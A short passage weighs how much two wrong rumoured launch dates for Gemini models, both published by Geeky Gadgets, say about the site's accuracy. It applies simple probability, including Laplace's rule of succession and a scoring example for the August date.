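Only two of these dates were unofficial rumours about a particular day or month: 17 July for Gemini 3.5 Pro and August for Gemini 4. Geeky Gadgets published both, and both were too early. Two misses are limited evidence about the site's accuracy. A site that was right half the time would get two in a row wrong one time in four, and one that was right three-quarters of the time would do so one time in sixteen. The two dates also concerned the same company during the same troubled summer, which makes them weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be.

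On 29 July a reader knew about only the first miss. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which is common for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After one miss and no hits, this gives the next date a one in three chance of being right. A reader who relied only on this rule would have scored 0.11 on August. A reader who also knew that Google had announced the start of pre-training eight days earlier had good reason to give August a much lower chance.
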